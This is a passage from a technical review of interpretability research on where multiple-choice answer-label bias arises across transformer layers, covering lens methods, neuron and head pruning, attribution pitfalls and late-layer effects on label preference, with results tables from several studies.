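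The other problem is that the residual stream grows with depth. At the rate StefanHex and TurnTrout measured in GPT-2 XL, a difference that stayed the same relative to the stream would grow about fourfold over 32 layers, so a heatmap of lengths would show it as concentrated at the end. Dividing each length by the typical size of the stream at that layer would correct for this growth. States that lead to different labels should also move apart near the output, whether or not the model is biased. Comparing correct runs that end in different letters would show how much distance is normal.

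#### Which weights the method removes

With the bias vector from the end of the network, Choi and colleagues choose rows of the unembedding to set to zero. Row i holds the weights that connect entry i of the final state to every token, so zeroing it means that entry i no longer affects any logit. In Llama-3 they zeroed 32 rows, about 0.05% of the model's weights. (The paper's introduction gives 0.002%, but 32 rows with one weight for each of 128,256 tokens come to 4.1 million weights out of 8 billion.) They score each row by

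score_i = Σ_j b_i W_ij

and zero the rows with the highest scores. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary instead of the answer labels, which makes it an odd choice. It measures how far entry i of the bias vector raises all the logits together, and a shift that is equal for every token changes no probability. An entry that raised every token's logit by 0.01 would score about 1,283. One that raised D by 3 and left all other tokens alone would score 3, although only the second has any effect on the answer. A rule aimed at the gap between D and B would score each entry by b_i (W_iD − W_iB).

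The pruning nevertheless helped two of the three models. The table shows accuracy and CKLD before and after pruning. CKLD measures the divergence between how often the model picks each label and how often that label is correct. The figures exclude the paper's other method, which adds an "I don't know" option. MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, accuracy | ARC-Challenge, CKLD | MMLU-Redux, accuracy | MMLU-Redux, CKLD |
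|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3 → 56.7% | 0.494 → 0.302 | 41.8 → 43.1% | 0.589 → 0.501 |
| Bloomz-7B | 43.9 → 46.8% | 0.283 → 0.191 | 28.0 → 31.0% | 0.661 → 0.326 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4 → 67.2% | 0.040 → 0.040 | 46.4 → 46.4% | 0.186 → 0.186 |

The improvement in Llama-3 is unlikely to be chance. Over eight runs with reshuffled options, its mean accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 53.2% to 57.4%, with standard deviations of about one point, but about 60% of its CKLD remained. The Mistral results are more telling, because pruning didn't reach whatever produces that model's preference. Mistral arguably had little bias to remove on ARC-Challenge, but its CKLD on MMLU-Redux was 0.186 and pruning left it unchanged. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the best ending for a passage, its CKLD rose slightly, from 0.341 to 0.345.

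Even in Llama-3, the results don't identify late components as the source of the preference. Pruning the unembedding leaves every layer unchanged and affects only how their combined output becomes logits. A preference written in layer 5 and carried to the end would shrink in the same way as one written in layer 31. A comparison with pruning 32 other rows of similar size would also show whether the gain depends on the bias vector at all.

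The side effects are larger than the slight decline the paper describes. Removing 32 rows lowered Llama-3's scores on news summaries by 17% to 19%, depending on the measure, while removing 8 rows hardly changed them.

### Late neurons and the digit 1

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, provide a cleaner test of the same idea, though on digits instead of answer labels. Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many real collections, such as populations and accounts:

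P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of such numbers begin with 1 and under 5% with 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew in a large public training corpus. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem whose answers contain every digit equally often, and all six produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, when an even share would be 10%. When a model made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more skewed towards small values.

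Shao and colleagues applied the logit lens to cases in which the model was unsure of the next digit. When the model ended up writing 1, that digit usually had no advantage in the middle layers and became strongly favoured in the last few. Larger digits emerged earlier and more gradually. The researchers also picked intermediate layers at which 1, 3 and 6 were about equally likely and tracked their probabilities from there. The probability of 1 rose fastest each time. This matches the second view, which predicts that the preference is absent midway and appears near the end. However, the researchers grouped the cases by the digit the model finally wrote, so the results show more directly how 1 comes to win than how much the model leans towards 1 across all predictions.

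The next step was to separate MLPs from attention. For any vector, Shao and colleagues rank all tokens by their decoded logits and score digit i as

DSC_i = S / rank(i)

where S is the sum of the ranks of all ten digits. A vector that puts 1 near the top of the vocabulary and the other digits far down gets a high score for 1. In the middle layers, the scores of the whole residual stream followed those of the attention output. In the later layers they followed the MLP output closely and the attention output hardly at all. Summed over all neurons, the scores for the ten digits correlated at 0.949 with the digits' frequencies in the corpus. Shao and colleagues don't claim that the corpus caused the bias, since showing that would require changing the training data.

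#### Removing the neurons

They then pruned the 0.01% of MLP neurons that most favoured the digit 1 (about 35 neurons in Llama-2-7B), but only while the model was writing digits. This is a better causal test than the GPT-2 edit because it removes neurons rather than supplying the answer. The frequency of 1 fell in all four models on all four multistep tasks, so these neurons do write part of the preference. The sharpest drop was in Mistral-7B on finding roots, from 21.6% of digits to 10.7%.

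Accuracy hardly changed, by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points. The table shows the results for linear equations. Shao and colleagues report the share of answers that went from wrong to right, and subtracting the net change in accuracy gives the share that went from right to wrong.

| Model | Frequency of 1 | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Net change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.2 → 13.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | +0.5 |
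| Mistral-7B | 14.5 → 10.9% | 1.9% | 1.8% | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 → 14.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.0 → 11.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% | +0.3 |

Shao and colleagues argue that the corrections are unlikely to be coincidental and that digit bias therefore causes some arithmetic errors. They checked corrected answers by hand and found that most had originally contained a wrong small digit. The argument is less convincing given the table, which shows that pruning spoiled nearly as many answers as it repaired in three of the four models. In Gemma, about 4% of the answers switched between right and wrong, while the frequency of the digit 1 barely changed. Any small disturbance would correct some answers and spoil others, and pruning the same number of random neurons would show how many.

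It is uncertain how much of this applies to answer labels. The study suggests that late MLPs favor common tokens by default, and that this affects the output when the question hasn't determined the answer. GPT-2's preference for "A", one of the most common words in English, would fit this explanation, but Llama-3's preference for D would not, at least if the relevant measure is frequency in ordinary text.

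### Heads that copy a letter or an option

MLPs can push a label regardless of the prompt, whereas an attention head has to take the label from somewhere in the prompt. In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues found heads that do this in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe these "correct letter heads" in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* and contrast them with the heads they identified themselves. At the last position, a correct letter head attends to the letters A, B, C and D in the prompt and copies the one it attends to most into the output logits. It acts in late layers, after the model has chosen an option, and links that option to its letter.

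Sun and colleagues describe what they call decision heads, which attend to the end of an option's text, usually the line break after it, and copy a code for that option to the last position. They found these heads by giving four models factual questions along with a passage that argued for a wrong answer. When the passage changed a model's choice, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a run without the passage. In Llama-3-8B, one head out of 1,024 had by far the largest effect. Replacing its output raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47 percentage points. Replacing only its attention weights, and leaving the content it copied unchanged, raised the probability by 42 points, so the passage had worked mainly by changing where the head attends.

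Sun and colleagues found a single direction in the states at the ends of the options that largely determines which option these heads attend to most. They could also steer the heads by adding this direction to any option's key (the part of its state that a head compares when it allocates attention), which made the model choose that option more often.

The study is about persuasion and doesn't measure answer bias, but the mechanism shows how a bias could enter. If the end of the last option scored slightly higher on that direction in every prompt, the decision heads would favour the last option regardless of its text. A preference for the letter D would arise more naturally in the letter heads, if they attended to "D" too much or copied it too strongly.

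The two preferences would enter at different depths. The main decision heads lie in layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, 18 of 32 in OLMo-2-7B, 29 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and 24 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. These layers are 53% to 67% of the way through the models, mostly before the late layers. Two of them are close to the hard decision layers of Aravindan and Kejriwal, which are layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B (a close relative of Llama-3-8B) and layer 25 in Qwen3-4B. Decision heads may well deliver the chosen option to the last position in these layers. A bias in their attention would then be part of the answer from that layer on, and later layers would only have to preserve it, as in the first view.

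A single head can also contribute a great deal without changing the answer. Sun and colleagues tested the same heads on questions that first lacked the necessary information and then supplied it. They copied one Qwen head's output from the informed run into the uninformed one. On average, the right option had trailed "cannot be determined" by 22.8 logits, and the copied output reduced that to 11.5, but the model changed its answer on only 6% of the questions.

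The evidence for biased letter heads is thin. The two GPT-2 heads attended more to "A" than to the right letter, as biased letter heads would, but Li and Gao's swaps suggest that heads contribute little to GPT-2's preference. The Chinchilla study covered only how the model gets answers right on one benchmark, and outside researchers can't repeat it because DeepMind has not released the model.

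## The view that the layer reading misleads

The two views so far assume the measurements are accurate. A sceptic can object that the instruments produce some of the bias that seems to run through the layers. The logit lens can favour some tokens over others, and a reading restricted to four letters can miss the answer the model is about to write. Studies that trace behaviour to single attention heads also have problems.

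### What the logit lens leaves out

The logit lens treats the later layers as adding nothing, which Belrose and colleagues call a somewhat arbitrary choice. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the network can come to rely on that vector, and a reading that leaves it out is wrong by a similar amount each time.

To measure this error, they averaged the probability of each token v over a large sample of text, once for the model's output, p(v), and once for the lens at layer ℓ, q_ℓ(v). An unbiased lens may be wrong in individual cases, but its averages match the model's. The mismatch is

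D_KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ_v p(v) log₂( p(v) / q_ℓ(v) )

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older model on which the lens was already known to work badly, the mismatch was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A 4-bit mismatch means the lens underestimates the probability of the tokens the model predicts by a factor of 16, on a geometric average. The outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

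These figures cover the whole vocabulary on ordinary text, so they don't show how much the lens distorts the gap between D and B. The gap is unaffected if the lens underestimates both letters equally. If it underestimates them unequally, a permutation test can't distinguish the error from answer bias, because a constant lens error stays the same in every order of the options, just as answer bias does.

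How much this matters depends on what the reading is used to claim. Suppose the average gap is +0.8 at layer 20 and zero at the output, because the later layers subtract 0.8 on every question. Leaving normalisation aside, the layer 20 reading is correct as a partial sum, since the stream at that point contributes +0.8 to the final gap, but it is wrong as a forecast of the model's answer. One way to find out what the +0.8 means is to remove it at layer 20 and run the remaining layers. If they still subtract 0.8, the output gap falls to −0.8, and the apparent preference was one of two fixed offsets that normally cancel. If the subtraction depended on D's lead, it stops, and the output gap stays near zero.

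The lens can also fail because layers represent the same information differently. Belrose and colleagues found that the overall pattern of variation in the stream drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the last token the model had read.

### What the tuned lens corrects and what it can hide

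The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of what the later layers add, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's representation into the kind the unembedding takes as input. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and adjusted A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the decoded probabilities matched the model's final output as closely as possible. The resulting lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better.

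"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens relies on features the model uses. The researchers erased one direction at a time from the residual stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The directions that most affected the lens also tended to affect the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

However, training the lens on the final output makes it harder to tell at which layer a preference arises. The table shows three imaginary models in which one or two layers shift the average gap between D and B on every question and no other layer changes it. The tuned lens is ideal and was trained on questions of the same kind.

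| What the layers do | Logit lens at layer 20 | Tuned lens at layer 20 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 adds 0.8 for D | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Layer 30 adds 0.8 for D | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Layer 5 adds 0.8, layer 30 removes it | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second model, nothing at layer 20 favours D, but training has set b_20 to include the 0.8 that D gains later. The tuned lens therefore makes a preference written at layer 30 look as if it was already present at layer 20 or earlier. In the third model, the lens hides a preference that a later layer removes. More generally, if a lens is unbiased in Belrose and colleagues' sense on multiple-choice questions, its average label probabilities at every layer must match those of the output. A flat line across the layers would then be a result of the lens's training.

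Published tuned lenses are trained on ordinary text, so they don't behave quite like this on multiple-choice questions and may instead reproduce patterns from that text. Using such lenses, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens were the top prediction more than 75% of the time after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third of the time at the output. They interpret these predictions as the model's own early guesses and ran further tests on the lens to support this. But a correction trained to predict the output would also favour common tokens when the stream contains little useful information. Their finding that the same model leans towards "A" in its middle layers is open to the same doubt, because "A" is also a common word.

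*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that the tuned lens's learned corrections may obscure intermediate steps. It cites 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues in which the tuned lens skipped more intermediate computation than the logit lens did. Using both lenses on the same prompts is an easy precaution. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, applied both to 100 yes/no reading questions with single-token labels. The choice of lens seemed to make little difference to its results, although the check used one random seed and only some of the layers.

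### When the labels are not what the model is about to write

The label gap between D and B can be 2.0 whether the two letters together hold 99% of the probability or a trillionth of it. The model may be about to write "b", "B)" or "The second option", none of which the gap includes. In the middle layers, the model may not yet have converted its choice to a letter, in which case a gap between letters can't show that choice. Wong and colleagues found signs that models first store an option's place in the list and only later convert it to a letter.

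Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, show how badly a restricted reading can go wrong. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get the question right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the scorer compared only those five numbers. But on 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely next token was a letter, because the model was answering the quoted question first. The five numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

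These tiny probabilities still looked like an ordinary forecast when rescaled to sum to one. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecast was on average no better than chance at ranking the questions a reader got right above those it got wrong (0.493, where 0.5 is chance). Deleting the quoted instruction stopped the models from starting their replies with a letter. When Guo and colleagues instead began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.615.

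They recommend reporting the option mass, which is the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens. A low mass is a reason for caution, but the scores can still carry information. In another test, the models judged whether their own answers were true, and "True" and "False" together held less than a ten-millionth of the probability on a typical question. The probability of "True" alone was useless as a measure of confidence, but the ratio of "True" to "False" at the same position ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.860 on a set of trivia questions.

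*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of tokenizing the space before the answer letter. According to Guo and colleagues, the choice changed accuracy by up to 11% and reordered some models in the rankings.

#### Raw scores and answer length

A different scoring error can produce an improvement out of nothing. DoLa, a method from 2024, tries to make models more factual by comparing each token's probability at the last layer with its probability at an earlier one. For every token of a candidate answer, it computes

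F = ln( q_last / q_early )

The original evaluation added up these values as if they were log-probabilities, although they had not gone through a softmax. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering off Course* that the raw values were all positive, so each extra token raised an answer's score. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this favours the right answer whenever it is the longest.

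Da Silva and colleagues dropped the early layer to show that length was enough. They shifted the last layer's logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and again skipped the softmax. The table shows the share of the total score that went to correct answers.

| Model | Normal scoring | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Constant added, no DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
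| Pythia-6.9B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The original study reported 0.64 for Llama 7B. With the softmax applied, about half of that gain disappeared, and Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed no gain.

This error does not affect the label gap when each label is a single token, because a constant added to both logits cancels. It occurs when researchers compare full-text options of different lengths. A raw logit for "A" plotted layer by layer is also hard to interpret, because it can rise while the probability of "A" stays the same.

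DoLa's difficulties are also relevant to the lens. Da Silva and colleagues found that right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer in most of the models they examined, so earlier layers provided little contrast. In Gemma 2 9B, the lens gave a single token a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers.

### The first token and the written answer

Even at the last layer, the label with the highest score may differ from the answer the model writes. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. The reply may open with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a word that matches a label but isn't the answer, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

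In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first-token choice disagreed with the written answer in six chat models. They took the highest-scoring label as the first-token choice and used a trained classifier to extract the written answer from the full reply. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, 13.2% for the 70B version, and 9% to 15% for three Mistral models. Llama2-7b-Chat scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens.

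When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-Chat showed a strong bias toward C on a set of opinion questions, with C as its first-token choice about 85% of the time. Its written answers were spread much more evenly, so much of that bias did not carry over to the text a reader would see.

In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the options were reordered. Part of that stability may come from refusals, since Llama2-7b-Chat declined to answer about half of the opinion questions and a refusal doesn't depend on the order of the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust than first-token choices. In Mistral, the only model it tested whose first tokens matched its written answers, the two were about equally robust.

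The mismatch does not always occur in newer models. When Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models write their own answers to 240 reading questions, the highest-scoring letter matched the written answer in every reply from which they could extract one. The first token can be a good guide to the written answer when the prompt leads the model to begin its reply with a letter. Researchers can check this on a sample of full replies.

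### What a score for an attention head measures

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines the meaning of the scores used to trace a bias to particular heads. It studies social bias, meaning prejudice about groups of people, rather than answer bias, but the methods are similar. Alam asked Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counted a reply as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined to. He then reproduced a published method that scores each head on both sets of replies and switches off the heads that score high only on the unfair ones.

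At first, the heads seemed to track the length of the reply. In Qwen, a map of head scores based only on length had a correlation of −0.950 with the fairness map. Alam then separated length from fairness by asking the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief replies, length explained 1% of the variation in the scores. Across all the replies, the wording of the prompt explained 64%. Alam still couldn't tell whether the scores reflected unfairness, because nearly all the unfair brief replies named a group and almost none of the fair ones did.

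The heads were not concentrated in late layers in either model, and switching them off never reduced unfairness. The one apparent improvement came from a version of Llama that gave unclassifiable replies 31% of the time. The procedure could detect effects, since switching off the heads that scored high only on fair replies reliably disrupted the models' tendency to refuse. Alam also switched off ten random sets of heads in the same layers. In Qwen, this produced unfairness rates from 0.64 to 1.00, against 0.76 for the intact model, so comparing a method with one random set gives very weak evidence.

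Answer bias is easier to study in this respect because a permutation test can separate the label from the content, which Alam's data didn't allow. But grouping runs by whether their answers were right, as Choi and colleagues did, makes the two hard to separate again.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested the stronger claim that a head carries a particular piece of computation. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, he looked for heads that mattered for simple tasks such as arithmetic with clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads damaged performance on the time problems far more than on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's original output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

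This head carried general context from one prompt to another, although it seems to control whether the model adds or subtracts. When Quirke copied its output from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But in a control where the two problems called for the same operation, the copied output raised it by 1.338. No head he tested transferred a specific operation cleanly, although he ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. His checks of the method succeeded only in easier settings, so the results don't rule out such heads.

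The same caution applies to a head whose removal weakens a preference for D, because the head may affect that preference without storing anything like "choose D". Still, the claim that late components write the preference requires less evidence than Quirke's test does. A head that raises D's score however the options are ordered contributes to the bias, even if it also does other things.

### What survives of the objection

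At the last layer, the lens skips no layers, so the average label gap over balanced orders is the model's actual preference for that token at that position. When an automated grader reads only a single letter, this preference directly affects the verdict, even if the model would have written something else in a longer reply.

For earlier layers, researchers can bypass the lens by changing the stream and letting the rest of the network run. Gupta and colleagues did this when they pasted a state from a sentiment task into an MMLU question. The pasted answer took over at about the depth where, according to the tuned lens, the top-ranked tokens had narrowed to the task's labels. This supports the lens's reading of when the model settles on a set of labels, but it doesn't test the lens's reading of which label the model favours within that set.

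The objection is strongest against claims about when a preference arises. If lens readings favour D from layer 15 to the output, only the output reading establishes a bias without further evidence. Claims about late components are better supported where an intervention agrees with the reading, as when Shao and colleagues removed the digit neurons. Li and Gao's ranking of GPT-2's layers still depends on the lens being accurate, because their edits also supplied the right answer.

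## Whether the last layers strengthen or correct the preference

The views' predictions first differ at the end of the network. If a preference for D forms early and later layers pass it on, the average label gap should stay level or grow over the last layers. If late components create the preference, the gap should first appear in those layers. The last layers might also shrink or reverse an earlier preference, and any bias at the output would then be the part they did not remove. Researchers have found several effects of late layers on a leading token, and these change the label gap in different ways.

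### Neurons that promote and suppress tokens

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) hypothesise that a transformer works in four stages with fuzzy boundaries. The earliest layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features of the context. From about the midpoint, layers turn those features into candidates for the next token, and the last few layers sharpen the prediction. They base this hypothesis on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

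Researchers sorted neurons by their weights. Multiplying a neuron's value vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's effect on every token's logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and barely changes the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Their number then falls, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

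In the planet question, where D leads B, a prediction neuron for D widens the lead. A suppression neuron widens the lead if it lowers B's score and narrows it if it lowers D's, so counting the neurons of each type isn't enough to show whether the last layers strengthen a preference. Both effects seem to occur. In some Pythia models, the logit lens predictions became less certain again in the final layers, which suggests that those layers lowered the score of a token that was too far ahead. These findings are averages over ordinary text, and the neurons that matter after "Answer:" may behave differently.

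*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same block of layers several times and found that their stages tend to mirror those of ordinary models. In most of the looped models, the prediction and suppression neurons are in the closing layers, which run only once.

An early lead is less likely to last than a late one. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that when one of the ten most common tokens was the top prediction after the first layer, a different token had replaced it by the output about 80% of the time. Replacements became rarer with depth. To check that the tuned lens wasn't creating these early leads, they retrained one with updates for the most frequent token cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early layers. An early lead for "A" that comes only from its being a common word should therefore usually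 disappear. Late leads can also be overturned, as Pythia's default to "positive" showed.

### How the chosen label gains its lead

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on answer labels. It tested Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on 1,000 questions each from HellaSwag and MMLU, plus 105 trivial ones such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Each question followed three solved examples and appeared four times, with the correct answer text at a different letter each time.

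To find the layer that determines the answer, the researchers gave the model two versions of each question, one with the correct answer at A and the other with it at B, and kept only the pairs it answered correctly both times. They then copied the state at the last position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the copied state decisively changed the answer to B from layer 24 onwards, and no later layer changed it back. A single attention head in layer 24 accounted for most of this effect.

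The logit lens shows the winning letter pulling ahead slightly later, with the largest jumps at layers 26 and 29. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the winner and the runner-up. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer had a noticeable effect on any answer letter, and some mainly affected particular letters. The MLPs raised all the letters by about the same amount, whereas late MLPs in GPT-2 push towards "A".

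So the last layers of Olmo strengthen a choice that attention has already made. Wiegreffe and colleagues place that choice in the middle layers, but layer 24 of 32 is in the last third of the network, so the result doesn't fit neatly with either of the first two views. If a bias had led to the wrong choice at layer 24, the same heads would presumably have strengthened that letter too. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work in which right and wrong predictions followed similar confidence curves across the layers, so growing confidence isn't a sign that the model is checking its answer.

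The solved examples also contribute to the late increase. Without them, Olmo's accuracy was about the same, but the winning letter no longer ended up with nearly all the probability. Some of the strengthening therefore reflects how clearly the prompt shows that the answer should be a letter, and would happen whichever letter was ahead.

Qwen comes closest to correcting a preference among the offered labels. At layer 20 of 28, it had a fairly strong preference for "A", which Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest may come from how common the token is. From layer 22 onwards, the four letters followed similar curves, so the network had removed the preference within about two layers, with several layers remaining.

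However, these curves cover only questions that Qwen answered correctly, so the averages exclude any questions where the preference for "A" survived and produced a wrong answer. The result shows that Qwen can correct the preference, but not how often it does. A permutation test on all the questions would show how much of the preference was left.

### The late switch with unusual labels

Wiegreffe and colleagues also replaced A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were no longer in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to the new labels, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. The random letters O, E, B and P had the same effect, but with 1, 2, 3 and 4 the probability of the usual letters stayed negligible.

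Evidence for the switch comes from copying states between runs as well as from the logit lens. When Wiegreffe and colleagues copied states from runs with the unusual letters into an ordinary run of Olmo, the answer changed decisively to the new letter only from layer 29, five layers later than in the experiment with A to D. This is direct evidence that the last few layers can replace a leading label, even when only three layers remain.

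It is less certain that the late layers were correcting a preference. The model may tend to answer A, B, C or D, with late heads overriding this when the prompt uses other letters. Or the state at layer 24 may represent something like "the first option", which the unembedding decodes as "A", and the later layers then convert this into the letter that the prompt gives to that option. Wong and colleagues found signs of this kind of conversion in other models. Another result from Olmo also points to it, since layer 29 again mattered most when the right option kept its place but the labels changed from letters to numbers. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the option's position and layer 29 the token at that position.

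The two explanations make different predictions about which familiar letter leads before the switch. If the model is converting a position into a label, "A" should lead when the right answer is the first option, Q, and "D" should lead when it is the last option, X. If the model is biased toward "A", that letter should lead wherever the right answer is in the list.

Correcting a bias between D and B is harder than correcting a bias toward an invalid label. The prompt shows that Q is a valid label and A isn't, and attention heads can use that information to make the correction. But a single planet question contains no evidence that the model chooses D too often. Because training covers many questions, a late layer could learn to subtract a fixed amount from D, but the prompt doesn't reveal how much of D's lead on this question comes from bias.

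### When late layers make the answer worse

Late layers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave older models up to 40 examples with false labels. The errors were consistent within each prompt. For example, every positive sentence might be labeled "negative". Up to a certain layer, accuracy was similar whether the labels were true or false. After that layer, accuracy kept rising with true labels but fell with false ones.

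Halawi and colleagues then switched off the layers after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT-2 XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX, or only the attention heads or MLPs in those layers. The table shows average accuracy on 14 classification datasets, in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Examples | Model | Intact | Late layers off | Late heads off | Late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
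| False | GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| False | GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| False | GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| True | GPT-2 XL | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| True | GPT-J | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| True | GPT-NeoX | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

The effect is clear in GPT-J, where switching off the late heads recovered about ten points, while switching off the late MLPs did almost nothing. The gain in GPT-NeoX is well within the noise.

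The heads responsible attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and copy them. Halawi and colleagues picked five such heads in GPT-J on a toy task. On average over the 14 real datasets, removing them closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, and removing five random heads closed much less of it. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label by 6.5 logits more than the true one, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of five.

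This isn't answer bias in the sense of a fixed preference for one label. Halawi and colleagues counted a label as the model's choice only when its probability was high compared with its usual value on that dataset, so a constant lean towards "positive" would cancel out. The false labels also changed from prompt to prompt. But the same kind of head could produce a label preference if most examples in a prompt had the same answer letter. That might help explain why Llama2-70b-Chat favoured C after a sample question ending in "Answer: C", though Wang and colleagues did not examine the model's internals.

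*Wrong Before Right* (2026) argues instead that late layers often correct answers that are wrong in the middle of the network. It tests this by scaling down what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream, while keeping those layers and the final normalisation in place. If late layers correct answers, this should do the most damage on questions where the middle layers favour the wrong answer. The first test on natural-language scenarios, with 96 pairs, was inconclusive. With the late additions removed completely, the comparison was 50% against 36%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The paper nevertheless concludes that the late layers cause the correction.

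Late attention heads that copy from the prompt can both improve and worsen answers in the same network, depending on whether the prompt is informative or misleading. This copying could also strengthen or weaken a preference for one label.

### Changing confidence without changing the label

Some late changes don't affect which label is most probable. For example, when Olmo's last layer raises the logits of all tokens by the same amount, the probabilities don't change.

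Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the model's confidence but not its choice. If D's logit is 2.0 higher than B's, D has 88% of their combined probability. Halving the logits reduces the gap to 1.0 and D's share to 73%. D is still ahead, so the bias remains, although a user who samples answers from the probabilities would see D less often.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found entropy neurons in the last layer that write large vectors to the residual stream but barely change any logit directly. In GPT-2 Small, these vectors lie almost entirely along about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions, which the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The vectors still make the stream larger, and the final normalisation divides by its size, so every logit difference shrinks.

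To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the effect on the model's predictions, both with and without holding the normalisation's divisor constant. Holding the divisor constant removed most of the effect for some entropy neurons, but the effect changed little for randomly chosen neurons. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small fires strongly when a passage repeats and the next token is easy to predict. Holding it at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident. Entropy neurons also appear in Llama-2-7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and several Pythia models.

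A second group, token frequency neurons, can change the winner. They push every token's logit up or down in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. If such neurons add t times the log frequency, the gap between "A" and "D" changes by

Δg(A, D) = t · ln( f_A / f_D )

where f_A and f_D are the frequencies of the two tokens in ordinary text. If "A" is ten times as common as "D" and t is 0.1, "A" gains 0.23. That is enough to decide a close question. With a negative t, "A" loses the same amount.

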